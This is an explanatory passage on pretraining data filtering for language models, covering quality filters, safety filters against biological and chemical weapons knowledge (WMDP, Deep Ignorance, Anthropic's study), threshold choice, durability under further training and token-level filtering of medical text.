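Filtering helps the small model and makes no difference to the large one. This fits the experiments in which junk hurt only small models. It does not explain why large models trained on everything did better than those trained on filtered text, since the two rank-2 rows are equal. The proof assumes unlimited data, but the raw pool is better only when data is scarce. The extra gain must come from either useful content in the rejected pages or a regularising effect, meaning that the junk makes it harder for the model to memorise. Mohri and colleagues note that if regularisation is the main cause, adding model-written text may work better than keeping the junk.

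### False statements

The matrix example also assumes that the model can tell junk from useful text from the inputs, which doesn't hold for a false statement in fluent English. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would learn the wrong capital, whatever its size.

They give a second small model for this case, in which a trained network answers a question by a weighted vote of the relevant training documents. Let $p$ be the share of the vote that is right, and suppose a filter keeps a share $a$ of the right documents and $b$ of the wrong ones. The probability of a correct answer after filtering is

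$$\frac{ap}{ap+b(1-p)},$$

which is higher than $p$ only if $a>b$. If 90% of the vote is right and a fact-checking filter keeps half the right documents and a tenth of the wrong ones, the probability rises to 98%. If a strict style filter keeps 1% of the right documents and 2% of the wrong ones, because the wrong ones happen to be better written, it falls to 82%. Existing quality filters may well be closer to the second case on some subjects, given that Gururangan and colleagues found almost no difference in classifier score between reliable and unreliable news outlets.

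To see how common false statements are, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages matching questions from four MMLU subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 refuted it. In medical genetics, the averages were 2.80 and 0.23. The other two subjects, college biology and world religions, were at least as lopsided. These are textbook facts with rare keywords, and few people have a motive to write falsehoods about them. The ratio could be far worse for subjects such as vaccines, elections or investment advice, which this check doesn't cover.

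### Limits and later tests

Mohri and colleagues also caution that their pool predates 2023 and so contains little AI-generated text. They do not know whether the growing amount of such text will be harmful. They also note that a small random sample contains far fewer duplicates than the full crawl. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of a small version of DCLM-Baseline and 83% of one built from 20 times as many crawl files, so much of the text in a large filtered dataset is repeated.

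They also did no post-training and gave every document equal weight. Their result shows that deleting text can make a large model worse, but a developer could keep all the text and still show the model good pages more often, as Fang and colleagues did with their document counts. Nobody has compared that option with the equally weighted raw pool at high compute.

Finally, all their models were dense, meaning that they use every parameter to process every token. Many current models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that these models tolerate repetition less well. Repetition began to noticeably harm dense models with 80 million parameters at eight passes over the data, and mixtures with the same number of active parameters at four. The mixtures fell behind the dense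 models at 32 passes. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, undid much of the harm.

Jha and colleagues also ran the closest later test of filtering itself. DCLM-Baseline keeps about one fortieth of the raw pool, so they compared 32 passes over it with a single pass over raw text, for the same total number of tokens. The raw text did better. When the number of passes was equal, however, more heavily filtered text always gave a lower loss. They conclude that a filter between the two extremes is probably best, and the compute estimates above suggest the same for current frontier models.

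In other work from 2026, the right amount to remove also depends on how much repetition the filter forces. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), the best choice in a small pool was documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles of quality for up to 5 billion training tokens, and those between the 90th and 99th after that. With larger pools, the results for different quality bands largely overlapped. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) argues for a strict filter in German, but its 28-billion-token core needed only about 3.6 passes to fill a 100-billion-token budget, which is within the range where repetition does little harm.

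The right number of repetitions also depends on how the developer scales up. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) varied the repetition of code, mathematics, Wikipedia and medical text. Larger models did best with fewer repetitions when the amount of training data was fixed, but with more when the data grew in proportion to the model. A developer who tunes the number of repetitions on a small model therefore has to consider the ratio of tokens to parameters before applying the result to a large one.

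Better training methods could shift the crossing point too. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined repetition, stronger regularisation, larger models and ensembles (separately trained models whose predictions are combined). They estimate that with unlimited compute, this combination would need 5.17 times less data than their baseline to reach the same loss. If such methods get more out of small datasets, strict filters would stay useful at larger compute budgets, although the methods might also get more out of the raw pool.

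These experiments all measure capability, so they are not evidence against safety filters. If large models learn even from shuffled pages, they will presumably learn from any dangerous pages left in the pool. Later experiments found that safety filters become more effective as models grow. A developer with enough compute might restore the botulism page that the quality classifier rejected, because it teaches the model something about food and bacteria. The developer would still have to decide separately whether a biosecurity filter should remove it.

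## Removing documents that teach dangerous knowledge

A developer deciding whether a safety filter should remove the botulism page has to define what the model should not know, find the documents that teach it, and check that removing them changes the model as intended. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took these steps for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the AI company Anthropic, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) took them for biological threats in *Deep Ignorance*, working at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops open models.

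Developers could instead train on everything and try to remove the knowledge afterwards, which researchers call unlearning. But existing unlearning methods often leave some of the knowledge in place or damage other abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but high costs, sorting errors and damage to dataset quality make it difficult at scale.

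### Defining the subject

Both groups used WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, to help define dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) created it in *The WMDP Benchmark* to measure a model's knowledge of subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at least two experts from different organisations checked each one, and the work cost more than $200,000. The conference version has 3,668 questions, each with four possible answers.

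A public test on how to build weapons would help people who want to build them. Li, Pan and colleagues therefore divided knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do. The highest is directly usable weapons knowledge, which they left out of the test. All the questions come from the middle level, expert knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the highest. They also mostly avoided questions about defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety rules, because removing it from a model could harm legitimate users.

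The test is useful only if a model that lacks the middle level of knowledge also lacks the highest. This is plausible for precursors, since someone who doesn't understand a basic technique can hardly use an advanced version of it. It is less certain for neighbours, because a model could know one of two related subjects and not the other. Li, Pan and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for misuse, but a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Developers use WMDP with this caveat. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for example, gives scores on the chemistry questions but does not treat high accuracy as proof that a model could help make chemical weapons.

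### Scoring the documents

Chen and colleagues tested six scoring methods, which fall into five kinds.

| Kind of scorer | How it scores a document | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model, trained on labelled examples, judges whether the document is harmful | moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, compares the document with written rules about harmful content | very high |
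| Holdout loss | Two models predict the document, and the score depends on how much better the one specialised in harmful text does | very high |
| fastText | A simple program looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words | very low |
| Name matching | A program counts names from a list of dangerous items, relative to the document's length | lowest |

The holdout score is closely related to the weights that Xie and colleagues used in DSIR. If $p_h$ is the model specialised in harmful text and $p_0$ is the ordinary one, the difference between their losses on a document of $T$ tokens is

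$$s(x)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_h(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p_0(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

This is the logarithm of a DSIR-style ratio, averaged over tokens, with language models in place of word counts.

To compare the scorers, Chen and colleagues needed documents already labeled harmful or harmless. They had none, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The harmless documents were its answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU. The harmful ones were answers that a version of the model trained only to be helpful gave to WMDP questions.

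They then calculated each scorer's F1 score from its precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and low if either precision or recall is low. A filter with 90% recall and 30% precision has an F1 of 0.45. The prompted classifier had the highest F1, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned classifier came second with 0.94. Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet on every document would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used the fine-tuned classifier for the full dataset.

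A high F1 on such a test can be misleading because F1 depends on how common harmful documents are. Suppose a scorer catches 95% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 0.95. On a web crawl where one document in a thousand is harmful, it would flag about 50 harmless documents for every harmful one, and its F1 would fall to 0.04. Chen and colleagues also read a sample of the documents their filter had flagged and found that they contained the targeted information. This checks precision but can't reveal what the filter missed.

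### Measuring the effect with paired models

Chen and colleagues trained models in pairs, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. Without the unfiltered model, nobody can tell how much the filter achieved. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers excluded some viral genomes. Training Evo 2 further on the excluded genomes improved some of its dual-use abilities, but nobody knows how well it would have done without the filtering.

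At the threshold that Chen and colleagues chose, WMDP accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gets 25%, so they measured how much of the advantage over guessing remained:

$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25}=\frac{5.8}{8.7}=0.67.$$

The filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing, or 33%. Subtracting the 25% makes sense if a model can answer a share $k$ of the questions without guessing and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $k+(1-k)/4$, so $k$ was 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one.

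Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points. If these are independent standard errors, the reduction is 33%, give or take about 6 percentage points, so the effect is probably real. But two thirds of the measured knowledge remained, and even the unfiltered model scored low. The result might not carry over to a model that answers most of the questions correctly.

For the retain domain, Chen and colleagues used chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, all of MMLU, mathematics, code and prose. They scored code and prose by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. The score was 2 minus the ratio of filtered to unfiltered perplexity, so a model with 2% higher perplexity would score 0.98. None of these measures dropped significantly at the chosen threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

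### When a better classifier makes a worse filter

Chen and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned classifier in combination with two other methods on full training runs. Adding name matching brought no consistent benefit, probably because the classifier already caught most documents with those names. The other combination was a two-step filter that used both the fine-tuned and the prompted classifier. Although the prompted classifier had the highest F1, models trained with the two-step filter did slightly better on WMDP than models trained without any filter.

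Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that labelled examples may capture what counts as harmful better than a written prompt does. Noise could also explain a small increase, but even then the filter failed to reduce dangerous knowledge. Possibly, a few documents teach the model most of what it knows about a subject. F1 counts every document equally, so a classifier could score well and still leave those few in.

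Quality filters have the same problem, since their scores also measure something other than the effect on the model. That is a good reason not to accept a safety filter based on its F1 score. Chen and colleagues propose trying influence functions, which estimate that effect directly.

### A keyword list followed by a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues started with better labels, because Li, Pan and colleagues had supplied 24,453 scientific papers on the sensitive biology behind WMDP and 66,360 on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues used the language model Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from the sensitive papers in their training set and check that each was relevant to biological risk. They kept a term only if sensitive papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences, which left 6,178 terms. Their filter flags any document that contains at least two of these terms.

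In a test that included web pages, the list caught 98% of the sensitive documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were sensitive. Its precision on ordinary pages is probably much lower, because over a third of the test documents were sensitive, a far higher share than on the web. The filter would flag the botulism page if the list contained the names of both the toxin and the bacterium.

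A classifier can then recheck the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a classifier trained on scientific papers would fail on other kinds of text, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles. They also added about 75,000 Llama-labelled web pages to the training data.

The keyword list saves a lot of compute because it runs on ordinary processors and flags only 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Running the classifier on those documents took about 0.2% of the compute used to train the model. Running it on every document would have taken about 2.6%, if the documents were similar in length. The whole procedure, including building the classifier, took 0.83% of training compute. This share would be smaller for a larger model trained on the same data, because training compute grows with the number of parameters but filtering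 compute does not.

### Choosing the threshold

A developer could derive the threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is harmful, $H$ the cost of keeping a harmful document and $B$ the cost of removing a harmless one. Removing the document is the better choice if $pH>(1-p)B$, which means

$$p>\frac{B}{B+H}.$$

O'Brien and colleagues used a threshold of 0.0105, and Chen and colleagues used 0.939. If the classifiers' scores were true probabilities, the first threshold would treat keeping a harmful document as 94 times worse than removing a harmless one, and the second would treat removing a harmless document as 15 times worse than keeping a harmful one. The two groups probably don't disagree this much, because classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability and neither group derived its threshold from such a ratio.

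O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.0105 because it removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of pretraining, and they would rather remove too much than miss something. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2%. The difference is small for such a large change in threshold, so the classifier must have scored most documents near one end of the scale or the other.

Chen and colleagues compared models trained at different thresholds and picked one with a good balance between the two domains. This method is better justified because it relies on the effect on the model. But it requires a training run for each threshold, and a good result picked from several is probably partly luck. Training a new pair of models at the same threshold would show how much of the 33% was luck.

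Deciding which topics to filter has similar consequences. To remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The weak filter left biology in related articles, and the strict one discarded a lot of useful material. The paper's own method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters and then erases them, made the model worse at biology than filtering did for the same loss on other subjects.

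One difficulty is that filtering whole documents is imprecise. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and removed the entire document if any chunk scored above the threshold. If the classifier wrongly flagged 2% of chunks at random, this rule would remove almost 10% of harmless documents with five chunks. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* notes that unwanted text often appears in otherwise harmless documents, which is an argument for removing individual tokens instead.

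### Replacing the removed documents

A filter leaves less text to train on, and a model trained on less text could do worse on WMDP because it is worse overall. Both groups therefore trained the filtered and unfiltered models on equal amounts of data. Chen and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others from a larger pool. O'Brien and colleagues removed 8.42% of documents, so they made about 1.09 passes through the remaining text. The results of Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that so little repetition does almost no harm.

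The kind of replacement text matters too. Replacing biology papers with random web pages would leave less science in the training data, and lower WMDP scores could then reflect weaker biology in general. In the final stage of training, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

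Replacing the filtered documents also means that the comparison measures the combined effect of filtering and replacement. The extra harmless science may have improved the filtered model, which would hide some of the damage done by the filter. Neither group reports a control model trained with an equal number of random science documents removed. Such a control would show how much of the fall in WMDP scores came from removing those particular documents.

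### Why multiple-choice scores can mislead

A model can often answer a multiple-choice question correctly without knowing the subject, because the way the options are written gives clues. In a longer version of *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues report that always choosing the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also gave three language models the four options without the question, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. One model's reported training cutoff was before WMDP came out, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain its score.

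All three models answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing them. If they had been guessing independently, this would have happened on about 20 questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 and used the other 868, which lowered the unfiltered model's score from 53% to 43%. A filtered model still scored 57% on the removed questions, so including them would have made the filter look less effective than it was.

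They also gave the models a test without visible options. The model sees only the question $q$, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each possible answer $a$, averaged over the answer's $|a|$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_t\mid q,a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}).$$

The answer with the highest average counts as the model's choice. Without averaging, a long answer would score low just for being long. The model can't compare the options with each other, so many clues disappear. This test uses 1,076 questions, after removing 197 that make no sense without the options, such as those with the answer "all of the above".

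A filtered model might also do badly because the filter removed documents in quiz format. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained both models further on almost 100,000 multiple-choice examples, after removing any that their keyword list flagged. Both models gained about 2 points on the 868 questions, and the gap stayed at roughly 10 points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the gap.

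### Results on both domains

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The final stage, which covered the last 50 billion tokens, contained more scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and instructions. The table shows percent accuracy on the two corrected biology-risk tests and MMLU, and average accuracy across four general tests including MMLU.

| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Biology risk, options shown | Biology risk, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
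|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| keywords | keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| keywords | keywords, then classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| keywords, then classifier | keywords, then classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| keywords, then classifier | keywords | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

Every filter brought the score with hidden options down to about the 25% expected from guessing. With visible options, the filters removed a third to a half of the advantage over guessing. Some clues in the options probably remained after the correction. The differences among the four filtered models mean little, because each score is based on 868 questions and has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

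The table is evidence that removing 8 to 9% of documents did little harm to general abilities. In their blog post about EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, the researchers say this surprised them and that they now worry more about removing too little than too much. The general average rose, but that isn't evidence that filtering makes models smarter. For the filter in the third row, nearly all of the rise came from LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, where the score rose from 47% to 54%. The average on the other three tests went from 59.0% to 59.2%.

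I think that conclusion is premature, because the tests leave out the knowledge most at risk. O'Brien and colleagues separately tested knowledge of harmless biology with school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap with WMDP. Doctors and public health workers need this knowledge, so a fair test of the retain domain would include questions they ask at work.

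The filter also removed many documents unrelated to biological weapons. In a few random examples, O'Brien and colleagues found a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short, and a question about protecting program code from copying. The filter also wrongly removed French translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had learned only from English text. Both the keyword list and the classifier had flagged these documents.

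A more serious weakness is that both groups used WMDP to build their filters and to test them. The sensitive papers O'Brien and colleagues used as labels include the sources of the test questions, and the harmful documents Chen and colleagues generated were answers to WMDP questions. BETR had the same advantage on the benchmarks it targeted. A filter could remove most of what WMDP covers but miss other dangerous knowledge. Researchers could check for this by leaving one area of biology out when building the filter and then testing the model on that area.

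### Further training and information in the prompt

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the effect of filtering lasts through further training. They trained their models for another 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from the sensitive papers. The filtered models improved on the biology-risk tests but stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. They also tested circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. Circuit breaking had worked about as well as filtering before the extra training but soon lost its effect. Even training on harmless Wikipedia text weakened it, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

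The 305 million tokens are about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining, so EleutherAI describes the models as resistant to retraining but not robust to it, and doesn't expect filtering to withstand unlimited amounts of good data. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also found, for medical knowledge, that filtering lasts better than unlearning after pretraining. The effect was stronger when the model was trained on filtered data and also trained during pretraining to predict medical text badly. To reach the loss of a model trained on unfiltered data, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much further training on medical papers as one trained only on filtered data.

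The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of sensitive papers. A filtered model did little better than guessing without the abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Whether filtering is enough protection therefore depends partly on what the model can look up.

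### Filtering out hacking skills

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot filtered the training data of a much larger open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to make it worse at cyberattacks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts the model in the 3-trillion-parameter class. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from both the training text and the tasks used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the model scored 81% on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, versus 90.5% for a version without these measures, and still did better than its predecessor.

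That is a reduction of about a tenth, much smaller than the effects on biology questions, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison. Because Moonshot changed both kinds of training data at once, the result also doesn't show how much the filtered text contributed. The subject may explain the smaller effect. Answering a WMDP biology question usually requires a specific fact, which a model is unlikely to learn if the documents containing it are removed. Finding a flaw in a program depends much more on understanding code, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep.

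## Filtering tokens rather than documents, and the cost of labelling errors

The invented botulism page mixes canning advice with facts about a toxin. A document-level filter has to keep both or discard both. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford removed only the unwanted tokens and compared the result with that of removing whole documents.

### Why a document is a coarse unit

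Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in FineWeb-Edu. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. So half of the text that a document filter discards is harmless, and most of the documents it keeps still contain some medical text.

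A model can learn a surprising amount from small fragments of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 (2019) on English documents that contained occasional fragments of French, and the model still learned basic French.

### Loss masking and token removal

Suppose a classifier has marked the unwanted tokens, and let $m_t$ be 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other. Loss masking trains the model on

$$-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{\sum_t m_t},$$

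so the model gets no practice at predicting marked tokens but still reads them as context. Token removal uses the same loss and also replaces each marked token in the input with a blank symbol.

Suppose a filter marks "botulinum toxin" in the sentence "The jar contained botulinum toxin, so she threw the beans away". Under loss masking, the model never learns to produce those two words, but it still learns to predict "she threw the beans away" after reading them. It could infer that botulinum toxin is a reason to throw food away. Token removal prevents this, but the model then trains on sentences with missing words.

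*Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) gives some evidence that context matters a lot. In its experiment, replacing some words in the training text with predictable substitutes made the models worse. Masking the loss on those words repaired none of the damage. Flagging them, so that the model could account for their unreliability in later predictions, repaired about 40%. Corrupted words are a different problem from dangerous ones, but in both cases the model can still learn from masked words as context.

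### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford tested their filter on medicine instead of weapons. Small models learn too little about weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, and Rathi and Radford could not afford to train large ones. Medical knowledge is easier to measure, and medicine is closely related to biology, which the model should still learn. They counted diagnoses, treatments, drugs, physiology and viruses as medicine, but not psychology, public health or childcare. They based this definition mostly on the topics of the medical exams they later used as tests, which favours the filter, much as WMDP did in the experiments on biological threats.

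They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and measured their loss on medical papers, biology papers, and papers from other fields. With 521-million-parameter models, they first varied the threshold so that the filters removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same medical loss, token filtering consistently gave a lower biology loss than document filtering.

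### Effective compute slowdown

To make differences in loss easier to interpret, Rathi and Radford converted them into compute. Let $C_f$ be the compute used to train a filtered model, and $C_u$ the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same medical loss. The effective compute slowdown is $C_f/C_u$.

Suppose unfiltered models reach a medical loss of 4.0 with 1 unit of compute, 3.5 with 10 units, 3.0 with 100 and 2.5 with 1,000. A filtered model trained with 1,000 units has a medical loss of 3.5. An unfiltered model reaches that loss with 10 units, so the slowdown is 1,000 / 10 = 100.

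For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown on medicine was over 7,000-fold for token removal and around 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures grew with model size. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size. The document-filtered model therefore predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-removal model about as well as one with 22 million.

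The figure of 7,000 needs some caution. An unfiltered model of 22 million parameters would be smaller than any in the main series, so the estimate probably extrapolates the unfiltered curve beyond its measured range. Converting loss to compute also magnifies differences, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to $C^{-0.1}$, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a loss 1.4 times as high, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a loss 2.4 times as high. Rathi and Radford also cleaned their test papers with the same labelling method they used to build the filter, so the test concentrates on the kind of token the filter is meant to detect.

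### Exams and open questions

Exam questions do not have that last problem. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on 122,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested them on medical questions from Indian entrance exams and the US licensing exam. The filtered models scored close to chance on both. Token filtering lowered scores further than document filtering did on the US exam and on MMLU's medical subjects. Token filtering also slightly reduced accuracy in biology, but they detected no loss in other sciences or the humanities.

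So a more than 200-fold difference in slowdown corresponded to a fairly modest difference in exam results, partly because scores can't fall much below chance even if the model loses more knowledge.

The methods differed more clearly on open-ended questions. Rathi and Radford turned the models into chatbots, asked them commonly searched health questions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. Token filtering reduced the rate of correct answers at least tenfold, while document filtering reduced it less. Answers to non-medical requests got only slightly worse.

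One of the sample questions was how adults usually get botulism. The unfiltered model gave the correct answer, food contaminated with the bacterium *Clostridium botulinum*. The document-filtered model's answer included salmonella and undercooked meat. The loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the token-removal model described botulism as a kind of cell division.

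### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

Those answers are wrong but fluent, and a developer would much rather have the model decline. A model might not be able to learn to refuse questions on a subject that was filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford tested this by fine-tuning the chatbots to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then asking them new questions of both kinds. They repeated the training three times for each model.

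| Pretraining data | Refusals of new health questions | Refusals of ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| Token removal | about twice the unfiltered model's rate | no notable increase |
| Loss masking | slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | almost none |
| Document filtering | only slightly more often than ordinary questions | frequent |

Refusal training therefore worked better after token removal than on the unfiltered model, but not after loss masking. It worked worst after document filtering, because the model could hardly distinguish the questions it should refuse from those it should answer. The form of the refusal was partly responsible, since the document-filtered model rarely refused ordinary questions when refusing meant producing a single special token instead of a sentence.

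Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. A model trained with token removal has had almost no training on medical terms, so almost any medical question is unfamiliar to it. They checked this by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated medical from non-medical tokens almost as well using the filtered models' activity as using the unfiltered model's, and the difference shrank as models grew. But the token-filtered models' activity was much less useful for telling neurology from infectious disease.

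A developer could therefore train such a model to refuse everything about infectious disease and medicine generally, but would struggle to make it answer questions about vaccines while refusing questions about toxins. The explanation also suggests why removing toxic text might have the opposite effect. Insults usually consist of ordinary words, so their vocabulary is still familiar to the model.

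### Labels from a model's internal features

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and having people or a large model label tokens individually would be slow. Rathi and Radford got their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features respond to a recognisable subject, such as health information.

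Rathi and Radford used a published autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open-weight models. Claude models described its roughly 16,000 features and picked out the medical ones, of which 600 remained after those with unreliable descriptions were discarded. Rathi and Radford marked a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, with the threshold set at four standard deviations above their average. They then marked neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active at all, and repeated this until there were no more to mark. This let them mark the whole phrase "insert the catheter" rather than just "catheter".

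They chose these settings mostly by looking at the results, so the labels rest on a heuristic. Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole training set would have taken too much compute, so they used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a smaller classifier. It combines two 224-million-parameter language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, because the words on both sides of "virus" determine whether it belongs to medicine or computing.

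The final classifier reached an F1 of 0.894 on web text, compared with 0.812 for a general-purpose text encoder of similar size. Scoring a token with the classifier takes about 8% of the compute needed to train a 1.8-billion-parameter model on that token, and less than 0.1% of the compute needed to train a 300-billion-parameter model on it.

The document classifier had a higher F1, at 0.941, but made a worse filter. The two scores measure different things, since a classifier can identify medical documents almost perfectly even when half the text in them is harmless. Among token classifiers, though, those with higher F1 generally made better filters when Rathi and Radford had each one remove exactly 20% of tokens.

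### The cost of wrong labels

To see how much accuracy matters, Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If the classifier's error rate is $e$ and a share $r$ of labels flip, the new error rate is

$$e'=e(1-r)+(1-e)r.$$

The best classifier disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens, so flipping 5% of labels raises the error rate to about 15%. In models of up to 521 million parameters, small increases like this made filtering much less effective. Further errors mattered less once the error rate was high.

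The experiment may understate the harm from a classifier that consistently misses one kind of text, because real errors are rarely random. A classifier that misses one scattered word in a hundred leaves few complete explanations in the data, but one that misses the same share of tokens by failing on every page in Portuguese could leave a whole textbook.

*Beyond Data Filtering* tested the effect of missed documents more directly, using a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The aim was to remove the Spanish. When even a few Spanish stories got past the filter, the model's Spanish improved quickly. The paper's own method, which erases dedicated parameters, was much less affected by missed stories. With 144 million missed Spanish tokens, the parameters left after erasure had learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from about one million.

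*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) used removable modules for the same purpose. When only part of the dual-use data was labelled, switching off a module also removed far more of the unwanted ability than filtering did.

### Making up for a poor classifier

A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold to catch nearly all the targeted documents. Glarou and Jaggi did this with a document classifier whose best F1 was 0.78. The threshold that gave this F1 would have left 15% of medical documents in the training data. They instead removed the highest-scoring documents until 20% of all tokens were gone. This caught 99% of medical documents, but fewer than half of the documents removed were medical.

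The trade can be worthwhile because filtering cut the share of medical documents left in the data from 15% to 1% while keeping most of the other text. A large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains. In Rathi and Radford's tests of loss masking, stricter thresholds gave a better balance between high medical loss and low general loss as the models grew. But they also made the models worse at everything else, so the developer loses both compute and model ability to bad labels.

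Two other findings matter for subjects without a suitable autoencoder. Token classifiers trained on sentence or document labels were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. A large token classifier trained on a weak classifier's labels became more accurate than the weak classifier, but a large document classifier did not.

Filtering also has to start early. When Rathi and Radford began filtering 40% of the way through training, the filter was about ten times less effective. A developer who cleans only the last part of the data to save work would therefore lose most of the benefit.

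### Text about a subject and text that teaches it

Rathi and Radford concede that their classifier marks tokens about medicine, although the aim is to remove tokens that make the model better at medicine. The filter would keep a chemistry lesson that mentions no drugs but might help a model reason about them. It could also remove part of a hospital's parking instructions, which might teach no medicine. Influence functions would try to estimate the effect of tokens on the model's medical ability.

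The results show that the substitute works well for medicine, where exam questions depend heavily on facts. They are weaker evidence that it would work for abilities that draw mostly on general skill. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved whether models can develop unsafe abilities from harmless data that passes a filter, and whether filtering can limit offensive hacking, which is closely tied to defensive security work.

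### Later tests

Glarou and Jaggi implemented token removal themselves and again filtered medical text from FineWeb-Edu. They measured how much each filter raised the loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with a model trained on unfiltered data. The document filter removed 20% of tokens, and the token filter removed 15%, or 20% for the largest model.

| Parameters | Documents: medicine | Documents: biology | Tokens: medicine | Tokens: biology |
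|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | +1.39 | +0.49 | +2.39 | +0.80 |
| 224 million | +1.24 | +0.30 | +2.47 | +0.61 |
| 521 million | +1.37 | +0.40 | +2.61 | +0.72 |
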